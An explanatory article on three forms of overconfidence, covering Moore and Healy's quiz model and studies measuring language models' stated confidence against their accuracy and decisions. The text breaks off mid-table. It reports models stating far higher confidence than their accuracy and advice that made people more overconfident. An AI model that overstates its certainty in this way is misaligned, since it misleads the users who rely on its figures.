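# Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in language models

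## What overestimation, overplacement and overprecision mean

Overconfidence means having more confidence than the facts justify. Psychologists use the word for three separate errors: thinking you did better than you did (overestimation), thinking your lead over others is larger than it is (overplacement), and being surer of a belief than its accuracy warrants (overprecision). Researchers now look for the same errors in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person or model can be overconfident in one sense and underconfident in another on the same task, so evidence of one error is poor evidence of another.

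Suppose a language model takes a ten-question test, then estimates that it got 7 questions right and that another model got 8. It also gives a 90% probability that its own score is between 6 and 8. Both models actually got 5.

Overestimation is the score a model predicts for itself minus its actual score, here 7 − 5 = +2. The only ground truth needed to calculate it is the model's own result.

Overplacement also depends on the rival's scores. It is the model's predicted lead over the rival minus its actual lead: (7 − 8) − (5 − 5) = −1. The negative result means underplacement, since the model put itself one point behind a rival it had tied with. The actual lead has to be subtracted because a model can be right that it is better. If it predicts 9 for itself and 6 for its rival, and both predictions are correct, its overplacement is zero. Overplacement also equals the model's overestimation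 of itself minus its overestimation of the rival, or (7 − 5) − (8 − 5). Here the model overestimated itself by two points and the rival by three, so it underplaced itself by one.

The definitions and the overplacement formula come from *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008), which found that hard quizzes produce this same mixture in people. It also found that roughly 64% of the empirical studies of overconfidence dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement, though all used the same name. An older, cruder test of overplacement is whether more than half of a group rate themselves above the group's median. If they do, some of them must be wrong, but the test does not show which ones.

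The model's 90% range, 6 to 8, missed the true score of 5, but this doesn't show overprecision, because sound 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. A single miss can refute only a claim of complete certainty. Overprecision shows only over many ranges, in the hit rate, which is the share of them that contain the true value. If the model gave 90% ranges on twenty unrelated tests, about two misses would be normal. If the ranges were sound, eight or more misses would happen only about four times in ten thousand, so a hit rate of 60% would be strong evidence that the ranges were too narrow.

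Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, faced the same difficulty with people, since each participant had only one score and no researcher could say how sure that person should have been of it. They instead asked participants how likely another, randomly chosen participant was to have got each possible score, which they could check against the real scores. A fully informed judge would report a distribution as spread out as the real scores, so overprecision is the real variance minus the reported one. In their first study, where people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, the reported distributions were too wide, with variances averaging 2.76 in the easy version and 3.43 in the hard one, against real variances of 1.07 and 1.24. Moore and Healy's students, on trivia quizzes, gave ranges that were too narrow. They were 90.5% confident in their ranges on average,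 but the ranges held the true score 73.1% of the time. The direction of the error can therefore change with the task and the way the question is asked.

People can be overprecise whether they rate themselves too high or too low. Prims and Moore describe a student who is sure she scored below 60% and came last, when she got 75% and finished around the class average. She underestimates her score and underplaces herself, and she is overprecise because she is too sure of both beliefs.

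### Item confidence and calibration

Most research on people, and much of it on models, asks after each question how likely the answer is to be correct, instead of asking for a predicted score. This measure, called item confidence, cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right is the same thing as overestimating your chance of being right. Suppose the model in the example had put 70% on each of its ten answers, which implies an expected score of 7, and got 5. One could say that it overestimated its score by two or that it was too sure of its ten answers, and no analysis of the ten numbers could separate the two descriptions. Moore and Healy found this design in about 74% of the overestimation studies they reviewed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a study of eleven models, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), who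 include Moore, acknowledge that their own measure has the same flaw. Their remedy is to ask for a score on the whole test and then for the certainty attached to that score. This can show when someone is too sure of an estimate that is too low.

Item confidence can still be used to check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated model should be right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the sizes of the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. Errors in opposite directions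 cancel in that figure. For example, if a model says 60% on half its answers and 100% on the rest, and gets 80% right in each half, the difference is zero but the ECE is 0.2.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets half its answers right and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. The ability to make this distinction is called discrimination. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

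### Where a model's confidence figure comes from

To measure a person's confidence, a researcher has little choice but to ask. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, lists three ways to measure a language model's confidence: asking it, reading the probabilities it computes, and sampling its answers repeatedly.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a choice among labelled classes. This works on any model, including those whose inner workings the developer keeps private. The numbers tend to be round. On one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

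The second route uses token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probabilities of the option letters when the model answers and rescales them to add up to one. If A gets 0.45 and the other letters together get 0.45, with the rest scattered over irrelevant tokens, the model's confidence in A is 0.5. The method breaks down when the model reasons in writing first. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is nearly certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem in a comparison they had planned in advance, which they moved to an appendix. They also could not get usable token probabilities for DeepSeek's models or for OpenAI's o3.

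Sampling estimates a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and counting how often it gives the same answer. If seven out of ten answers are identical, the confidence is 0.7. This method needs no access to the model's internals and also works for questions with free-form answers. However, it measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake ten times out of ten gets a confidence of 1.0.

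Stated confidence and token probabilities can give different results. For GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence had an ECE close to that of token probabilities and often slightly better, while the token probabilities were higher. Kumaran tested GPT-4o and three other non-reasoning models and found that token probabilities better indicated which answers were correct, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. These results are compatible because ECE measures calibration and AUROC measures discrimination, and because Michael and colleagues' models had mostly reasoned in writing before answering, which makes token probabilities an unreliable measure of confidence.

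The confidence a small model states can be almost uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models of three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds the worst failures on hard ten-option questions, where a model's first-token probabilities are widely spread but it still expresses confidence in words.

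### Stated confidence and behaviour

A model's stated confidence may not match whatever guides its behaviour. One way to test this is to vary the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining to answer scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is about 9% when λ is 0.1 and about 99% when λ is 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty over that range and found no significant change in either the models' stated confidence or their willingness to answer. It is reasonable for stated confidence to stay the same, since the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right, but the models should have declined more questions as the penalty rose. Under heavy penalties, they lost far more points than they would have by following a simple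 rule that declined questions based on their own stated confidence.

In Kumaran's experiment, models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing what would follow. Later each model saw its own answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". Confidence ratings given as labelled classes predicted that choice better than they predicted correctness in all eight pairings of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed little or no such gap in seven of the eight. A model that declined whenever its confidence fell below some threshold would produce the same pattern in its ratings, even if its confidence reflected only evidence about the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probabilities. What remained still predicted the choice but was near chance at predicting correctness.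 He concludes that stated confidence largely reflects the model's willingness to commit to its answer.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials. The model declined to answer less often when they shifted it toward high confidence and more often when they shifted it toward low confidence. They found that stated confidence and token probability each reflected only part of the model's internal state.

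*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a stricter test. The researcher collects a model's stated probabilities in one conversation and its actions in another. If the stated probabilities are the beliefs the model acts on, then among the cases where it said 30%, its actions should be no different when the event was true than when it was false. Any difference means the actions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

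The most recent evidence gives more support to stated probabilities, at least in strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026) inferred each model's underlying belief from a large number of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. The share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones, whose actions also fitted the inferred belief less well. A win probability stated by a leading model of late 2026 therefore deserves more trust as a guide to what the model will do than one stated by an older or smaller model, though it may still be inaccurate.

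### The link to war

These distinctions bear on the mutual optimism account of war, in which wars start because both sides expect to do well by fighting. One government might put its chance of winning at 70% while its rival puts its own at 60%, which adds up to 130% although at most one of them can win. How large the excess must be before fighting looks better than a settlement depends on what the war would cost. Overconfidence is usually blamed for this optimism, often without saying which kind. Moore and Healy list wars among the things researchers have blamed on overconfidence, along with strikes, litigation and stock market bubbles, and *Overconfidence is universal?* repeats the claim that overconfident leaders are more likely to go to war even against the odds. Neither passage specifies the kind of overconfidence. A government might overrate its own army, exaggerate its advantage over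 the enemy's, or hold a reasonable estimate of the balance with far too little doubt around it. A government that overrates its own army by two points and the enemy's by three, like the model in the ten-question test, is overconfident by the most studied definition but would be more reluctant to fight than the facts warrant.

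## Why the three forms come apart in people

On hard tasks, people tend to overrate themselves and overrate their rivals by more, as the model did in the ten-question example. On easy tasks, they tend to underrate themselves and underrate their rivals by more, so they think they did better than others. Moore and Healy's 2008 explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. The less someone knows, the closer a sensible guess stays to what they expected beforehand, so the explanation doesn't rely on vanity or modesty.

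Until then the findings had looked contradictory, partly because researchers interested in different errors had studied different tasks. Those who found overestimation mostly used difficult trivia questions, while those who found the most striking overplacement asked about easier things, such as driving a car or getting along with others. People readily place themselves below others on a hard enough task. In a study by Windschitl, Kruger and Simms that Moore and Healy cite, participants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon, although the true average chance within the same pool has to be 50%, ignoring ties.

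### A model of a quiz taker

Moore and Healy treat a quiz score X as the sum of two parts, X = S + L. S is the average score of everyone who takes the quiz, so it measures how easy the quiz is. L is the difference between one person's score and that average, which comes from skill or luck. Before the quiz, a taker expects S to be about m, with variance vS (variance measures how widely a quantity might stray from its expected value). She has no reason yet to think she is better or worse than anyone else, so she expects L to be about zero, with variance vL. She therefore expects everyone, including herself, to score about m.

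After the quiz, but before seeing her marks, she has a feeling about how she did. The model represents this feeling as a signal, Y = X + E, where E is an error with mean zero and variance vE. The feeling is right on average, but may be too high or too low on any one quiz. She has no such feeling about anybody else's score, so she can only use her own signal to estimate how easy the quiz was.

If these quantities all follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule makes her new estimate a weighted average of m and her signal. The weight on the signal is its covariance with the score she is estimating, divided by the signal's own variance, which is vS + vL + vE. Her own score has both S and L in common with the signal, so the covariance is vS + vL. Another person's score has only S in common with it, so the covariance is vS. The rest of the weight goes to m:

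- for her own score, the weight on m is vE / (vS + vL + vE);
- for another person's score, the weight on m is (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE).

Moore and Healy's article mistakenly prints the second expression as the weight for one's own score. If the signal had no error, vE would be zero and the quiz taker would know her score, so the weight on her prior expectation should also be zero. The printed expression would instead make it vL / (vS + vL). Moore and Healy write on the following page that someone who observed her score without error should believe it in full. The mistake would also remove the effect they set out to explain, because if both scores had the same weight, nobody would expect to do better or worse than others.

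Suppose that the prior expectation m is 5 and that vS, vL and vE are 6, 2 and 2. The weight on the prior expectation is then 0.2 for her own score and 0.4 for the other person's. If both scored 1 and her signal is accurate, she estimates 1.8 for herself (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) and 2.6 for the other person (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1). She therefore overestimates her score and underplaces herself, each by 0.8. If both scored 9 instead, she estimates 8.2 and 7.4, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself, again by 0.8 each.

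Psychologists already knew half of this pattern as the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard tasks but less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Earlier work, including a 1994 paper by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, had explained the effect as regression. When people know their results imperfectly, their estimates stay nearer the middle than the results do. Moore and Healy extended this reasoning to estimates of other people's results, where the regression is stronger.

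In the model, "hard" means harder than expected. If the quiz taker had expected a score of 1 and got 1, she would make neither error, however difficult the questions were. Her estimates are also the best she could make with what she knew. A surprisingly low signal is probably partly error, so she is right to discount it, and she looks overconfident only to a researcher who has seen her score. If her expectations are right on average for the quizzes she takes, her errors cancel out over all of them, but not in a study that uses only the hard ones. Moore and Healy use this to explain an older finding that overconfidence shrinks when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar category, since a random draw includes easy questions too.

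People are not perfect Bayesians, and Moore and Healy do not claim that they are. Their explanation for the direction of each error assumes only that the new estimate falls somewhere between the prior expectation and the evidence.

### Separating the two errors

The model also covers cases where one error appears without the other. If the quiz taker learns her score exactly, overestimation disappears. But she still can't tell how much of the score reflects the ease of the quiz and how much reflects her own luck and skill, so she underplaces herself. With the variances above and a known score of 1, she estimates 2.0 for the other person. If her signal is very noisy, with an error variance of 90 for example, she estimates about 4.7 for herself and 4.8 for the other. She now overestimates her score by 3.7 points but hardly misplaces herself, because she has learned almost nothing about either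 of them.

In July 2023, 381 baseball fans guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it fell within ten pounds, which is hard for the guesser to judge. On average, they got 1.85 right but believed they had got 5.40, and they put the average score of the other participants at 5.28. They overestimated their scores by about three and a half points but overplaced themselves by only 0.10, which is close to the errors a worthless signal would produce.

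The model fails when people's sense of how they did is biased. Ten months later, 138 of the same people saw ten badly blurred images for a quarter of a second each and chose which of two things each image showed. They got 5.57 right on average but thought they had got 2.36, even though random choices would average 5. They apparently counted a guess as a failure. Since the model assumes that people's sense of how they did is right on average, it can't easily produce an estimate so far below both the true score and the chance score.

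### The experiment

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. Each of the six topics had an easy, a medium and a hard quiz, and the students could not predict the order. They earned up to $25 for their rank on a quiz and a further amount for accurate forecasts.

A student made a forecast by setting eleven sliders to show how likely she thought each score from 0 to 10 was. She earned 1 + 2p − q dollars, where p is the probability she had put on the score that occurred and q is the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities. Putting 100% on one score earned $2 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong, while spreading the probability evenly earned $1.09 whatever the score. Under this rule, a student earns the most on average by reporting what she believes.

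Students predicted their own score and the score of a randomly selected earlier participant. Moore and Healy used one person rather than a group average because an average varies much less than one person's score, so a student could reasonably be more certain of it. The students made both predictions before the quiz, when they knew nothing about it, and again after finishing it. They then marked their own answers and predicted the other person's score once more.

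Before the quizzes, students' average forecast was 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person. The table gives the averages by difficulty, with the estimates students made after the quiz but before marking it.

| Quiz | Score expected beforehand | Actual score | Estimate for self | Estimate for other | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.16 | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
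| Medium | 5.30 | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 5.63 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

Overplacement differs a little from the gap between the two estimates because the comparison participants actually scored slightly higher. Both errors were near zero on the medium quizzes, where scores were closest to expectations. On the easy and hard quizzes, each error had the sign the theory predicts.

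Across the 18 quizzes, those that produced more overestimation tended to produce less overplacement (a correlation of −0.64). Among students taking the same quiz, the correlation was positive (0.29), mostly because both measures rise with a student's estimate of her own score and fall with her actual score.

Moore and Healy also predicted each estimate from the student's earlier forecast, her actual score and the average score on that quiz. For estimates of the student's own score, the weights were 0.08, 0.86 and 0.02, in that order. For estimates of the other person's score, they were 0.28, 0.31 and 0.35. The students therefore relied more on prior expectations when judging others, as the theory requires. The large weight on the quiz average shows that they also had information the basic model leaves out, since they could judge from the questions, and not only from their own performance,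 how hard others would find the quiz.

Students' errors in estimating their own scores were larger on hard quizzes than on easy ones, partly because scores on hard quizzes were further from what students had expected (4.9 points against 3.7). But the errors were also a larger share of that gap, about 16% against 6%. Moore and Healy suggest that students had better information on easy quizzes. Someone asked for the capital of the United States knows whether she is right and can assume that others are too, while someone asked which album outsold Michael Jackson's *Thriller* often can't judge her own answer or anyone else's.

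The gap between students' estimates of their own scores and of others' scores persisted after they learned their own marks. Moore and Healy report in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter account of the same experiment, that on hard quizzes students believed they were 1.45 points behind others before marking and 1.70 points behind after. The model predicts this widening because a student who knows her low score no longer pulls her own estimate up towards her expectation, but still pulls up her estimate of others. On easy quizzes, students believed they were ahead by 0.39 points before marking and 0.37 after, perhaps because they already had a good idea of their scores.

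Students got full feedback after every quiz, but neither error shrank steadily over the 18 rounds. One would expect this if the errors came from missing information, because feedback on one quiz doesn't tell a student how she did on the next.

The same reasoning fits some beliefs about risk outside the laboratory. Studies that Moore and Healy cite found that smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but think they are at less risk than other smokers. Women make similar judgments about breast cancer. If the true risk is lower than people would guess without information, they will overestimate their own risk, and they will overestimate other people's risk even more because they know less about them.

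### Overprecision

Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory does little to predict when overprecision should occur. The model takes a person's believed variances as given and derives her estimates from them. Overprecision is an error in those variances, so the model does not produce it.

The students were still overprecise, especially before the quiz, when they knew least. Their ranges of about 90% confidence contained the actual score 55.1% of the time before the quiz, 85.6% after it and 84.4% once they had marked their own answers, or 73.1% overall. The design probably made the early forecasts look worse, because most scores on two thirds of the quizzes were close to 9 or close to 1, and students who put their probability in the middle of the scale missed them. But confidence exceeded accuracy at every stage and every level of difficulty, whether students were estimating their own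 scores or someone else's. Students claimed to be certain on a fifth of all estimates.

Students who gave wider ranges for their own score after the quiz tended to have estimates further from their actual score (a correlation of 0.54), so they knew roughly when they were unsure, but not how unsure to be. Soll, Palley, Moore and colleagues similarly find in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people are aware of gaps in their knowledge but don't know how to account for them in a probability distribution, so they put too much probability around their favoured answer.

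Overprecision can make the other errors smaller. Suppose the quiz taker with a true score of 1 believed that her signal's error variance was 0.5 when it was really 2. She would put a weight of only 0.06 on her prior expectation and estimate 1.2 instead of 1.8. She would be too sure of her estimate, but it would be closer to the truth on average. In the experiment, students with narrower ranges for their own scores overestimated less on hard quizzes and underestimated less on easy ones, and those with narrower ranges for the other person made smaller placement errors. These results are limited evidence that overprecision reduced the errors, because students who simply knew more would also give narrower ranges and better estimates.

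### Wishful thinking as a rival explanation

A common alternative explanation is that people believe what they would like to be true. Moore and Small (2007), who developed an earlier version of the information theory, note that psychologists have often attributed better-than-average beliefs to a desire to see oneself positively. This fits the many surveys in which drivers or students rate themselves highly.

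Moore and Healy reply that wishful thinking would make people overconfident everywhere. It doesn't explain why people underestimate their scores on easy quizzes, or why they think they are worse than others on hard ones. The students' forecasts before each quiz are also evidence against it. At that point only the payment for accuracy limited their hopes, and they had answered an advertisement for a trivia study, which should have attracted people who thought they were good at trivia. Yet on average they expected to do no better than the person they were compared with.

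But motives do affect confidence, and Moore and Healy call these effects real and robust. People lower their predictions as the moment of performance approaches, and they are more optimistic about a hypothetical task than a real one. Their information need not change in either case, so the theory can't explain these shifts. It also can't easily explain cultural differences. *Overconfidence is universal?* cites research on populations that are far less overconfident than Westerners, and sometimes self-critical, even on hidden measures of behaviour where people have little reason to pretend.

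A related view is that people overstate their ability in order to impress others. In *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) tested this against Bayesian updating using the relative ability judgments of 1,016 people. They accept that most people can rationally rank themselves above the median, but they derive other restrictions that rational judgments should satisfy, and they favour the signalling explanation. This evidence is hard to compare directly with the quiz experiment, because the Carnegie Mellon students entered their forecasts on a computer and earned money for accuracy, which gave them little reason to show off. A wish to impress might well be the main influence where accuracy earns less money and an audience is watching. But it would not by itself explain why people underplace themselves on hard quizzes. Moore and Healy mention one possible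 explanation, which is that claiming too much status can get a person ostracised.

Both processes probably operate. Differences in information explain why the errors change sign with difficulty, and motives can shift the whole set of estimates up or down. A trivia quiz for a few dollars is a weak test of wishful thinking, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large that shift would be when people care deeply about the result.

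Another explanation for misplacement is that people asked to compare themselves with others think about themselves and neglect the others. Someone who finds juggling hard rates herself below average, forgetting that everyone finds it hard. This can't account for Moore and Healy's results, because their students estimated each score separately and the researchers calculated the difference. However, misplacement is generally stronger when researchers ask for the comparison directly, and the information theory doesn't explain that. Some later work attributes the difference to the format of the questions.

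### Whether some people are overconfident in general

The theory describes the average person on a given task, so it does not settle whether some people are consistently more overconfident than others, or whether the same people make all three errors. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) write that it is unclear whether overconfidence is specific to certain subject areas or is a general and fairly stable trait. Their work deals mainly with overestimation.

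Moore and Healy found no significant links between any of the three errors and personality, gender, narcissism or cognitive ability. But with 82 participants, they could detect only correlations above about 0.22, so they would have missed a weak general trait.

The baseball fans provide a larger test. They guessed weights, forecast the winners of ten games and solved ten visual puzzles, and after each task they estimated their own score, the average score and the spread of everyone's scores. A person's overestimation on one task correlated on average at only 0.12 with their overestimation on another. The average correlation was 0.10 for overplacement and 0.68 for overprecision. Those who returned ten months later showed much the same pattern (0.15, 0.19 and 0.65). Overestimating one's baseball forecasting is therefore a poor predictor of overestimating one's puzzle solving, whereas people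 who report a narrow spread on one task usually do so on the next.

The high figure for overprecision is somewhat suspect. Overestimation is calculated by subtracting each person's own score, which varies a good deal by luck on a ten-question test. Prims and Moore's study calculates overprecision by subtracting the reported spread from a number that is the same for everyone, so its correlations only measure whether people moved the sliders in a similar way each time. On average, people's distributions were too wide on all three tests, so the group was not overprecise, even though individuals gave consistently wide or consistently narrow distributions.

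Another 242 people each estimated their own score and expressed their certainty about that estimate in four ways: on a seven-point scale, with a bet of up to a dollar, as a 90% range and as a distribution across sliders. The average correlation between these measures was only 0.11, compared with 0.46 for simulated agents that had one coherent belief and a similar amount of noise in their answers. Perhaps people have no exact degree of certainty that every method can measure, and make up an answer to suit the question.

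Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach the opposite conclusion. They acknowledge that correlations between single measures are usually modest. But when they analysed many measures together, as researchers do for intelligence or personality, they found a component shared by all three forms, which they call core overconfidence. It was stable over both short and long periods, and it was related to narcissism and to how willing people are to consider evidence against their views. It remained when the researchers reduced the correlations in accuracy between tasks, so it doesn't come only from some people doing badly on every task.

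The two sets of results disagree less than they appear to. Averaging many noisy tests brings out whatever they have in common. If overestimation on any two tests correlates at 0.12, the standard formula for combining tests implies that an average over twenty of them would have a reliability of about 0.73. A trait could therefore be real and measurable with enough tests, yet barely predict what a person will do on any one of them.

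Overestimation and overplacement can also move in opposite directions if they share an underlying trait, because the trait concerns differences between people facing the same task, while the correlation of −0.64 concerns differences between tasks. When a quiz is hard, nearly everyone may shift towards overestimating their scores and placing themselves too low, while the person who was most confident at the start remains more confident than the rest.

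## Overestimation: how models judge their own accuracy and predict their own scores

Language models, like people, tend to be right less often than they claim, and the gap is usually widest on the questions they find hardest. Most of the evidence comes from models' confidence in individual answers, which can't separate overestimation from overprecision.

A predicted score avoids that problem, but few researchers have asked models for one. Others ask the model, before it attempts each task, how likely it is to complete it, then average these chances over many tasks. That average is a predicted success rate, although the model never judges the whole set at once.

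### Confidence in single answers

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published a test of how confident models are in their individual answers. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, from Claude Haiku 3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and got 79% right.

That nine-point gap is the net result of larger errors in opposite directions. The table shows averages over the eleven models for four of the tests, calculated from each model's results.

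| Test | Correct | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |

The average gap therefore depends on the mix of tests. A researcher who used only SciQ and SAT-EN would have concluded that models are underconfident.

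On the logic puzzles, four of the models got more than 95% right. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, while stating confidence of 64% to 90%. GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and 86% confident, while OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time and only 82% confident. Overconfidence thus depended on how hard the puzzles were for each model. The sample is small, with 86 of the 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

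The models were less confident on SAT-EN than on BoolQ although they did better on SAT-EN, so difficulty doesn't explain everything. The wording may have contributed. On BoolQ, each model gave one probability for its answer, while on the multiple-choice tests it divided its confidence among all the options, which may encourage it to assign less to the answer it chose. But the wording can't explain the 37-point swing between SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, because both used the multiple-choice version.

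In another test, HaluEval, the researchers showed each model ready-made answers, half of them false, and told it that all the answers were its own. This measures whether a model can spot a false answer, which is a different skill from judging its own work.

Comparisons between tests always mix difficulty with subject matter, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies only the difficulty. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American life tables supply the true probability. For a person of sex s who has reached age a, a guess of k with a margin of r is right with probability

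p = Σ Sᵢ(a, s) · qᵢ(s), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving from age a to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Nobody can do better than the best guess allows, and that ceiling averages 56.8% over all the questions. The models averaged between 48% and 55%, so most of them guessed nearly as well as possible. Any large error in their confidence came from misjudging how much lifespans vary.

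In LifeEval, when the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Within twenty years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between these levels, while stated confidence rose by only 46. These results don't isolate overestimation. A model's stated chance of landing inside a fixed window measures how precisely it thinks it knows the answer, so the results are equally good evidence of overprecision.

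The models differed widely in how much they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence rose as the questions became harder. A value of 1 means roughly that the model ignored difficulty, and 0 that it adjusted fully. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, and its confidence averaged 80% although it was right 53% of the time. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73 and the five reasoning models 0.17. On average, the reasoning models were hardly overconfident, with a stated confidence of 53.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%.

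Some of that advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for figures from them. It found strong evidence of such figures in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and about half of o3's. Excluding every response with any such evidence leaves 45 or fewer for each of these models, too few to judge. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692 responses with no sign of the tables, and its value on those was 0.18, against 0.60 for GPT-4o on a similar number of responses. So at least one reasoning model adjusted its confidence to difficulty without visibly using figures from the tables.

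### People and models on the same questions

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people as well as models, which Michael and colleagues did not. It used 10,000 yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The researchers made them by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, according to logical rules. For example, if one place lies in a second, and the second lies in a third, then the first lies in the third. Five models answered all the questions, and 545 people recruited online each answered ten from a subset of 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand. The results below are for that subset.

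| | Correct | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

People did about as well as GPT-4o and were far less overconfident. Unlike the models, they had a financial incentive to report their confidence honestly. The researchers picked one of each person's questions and drew a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was below the person's stated probability, she won $5 if her answer was right. Otherwise, she entered a lottery that paid $5 with a probability equal to the number. If she overstated her confidence, her prize would sometimes depend on her own answer when the lottery offered better odds.

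The comparison left out 43 people who rarely gave a confidence of 50% or more, on the reasonable grounds that someone who thinks their answer to a yes-or-no question is probably wrong should switch to the other answer. Including them lowers average human confidence by about 1.5 points, so leaving them out did not make people look better calibrated.

Some of the models' gap may come from faulty questions. o1's gap was 22 points on all 10,000 questions but 15 on the hand-checked ones. If some of the unchecked questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, a confident model would look overconfident when it was right. GPT-3.5's result of 35% is similarly odd, since ignorance alone wouldn't make it do worse than tossing a coin.

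The models' confidence did help predict their accuracy. A ten-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points for GPT-4o, but only about five points for people. Sun and colleagues take this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least are least aware of it, because the models' bias grew as they became less sure. A simpler reading is that the models used only a small part of the scale. GPT-4o's confidence clustered around 94%, with a standard deviation of about five points. People's had a standard deviation of 20 points, and people gave exactly even odds on nearly 35% of their answers. If a model's confidence rarely goes below 85%, small differences in it have to represent large differences in accuracy. Users who knew this could correct for it, but taking the figures literally would mislead them.

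In a second experiment, people answered questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points. Confidence rose by more, so overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Advice from an overconfident model can therefore make people both more accurate and more overconfident.

### Predicted scores on a quiz

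Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted Moore and Healy's quizzes for models in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They could not get the original trivia questions, so they used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, with ten questions in each prompt. They mainly tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from the first half of 2024.

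They asked for the predicted score in two ways. In the quiz version, the model answered ten questions and estimated in the same reply how many it had got right. In the other version, which they call answer-free confidence estimation, the model read the ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. A separate prompt then collected the answers. The results for four smaller or less prominent models on expert physics show the effect of asking for the estimate separately.

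| Model | Correct (quiz) | Predicted with answers | Correct (separate) | Predicted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.7% | 92.8% | 34.4% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.4% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.8% | 81.1% | 42.2% | 73.9% |
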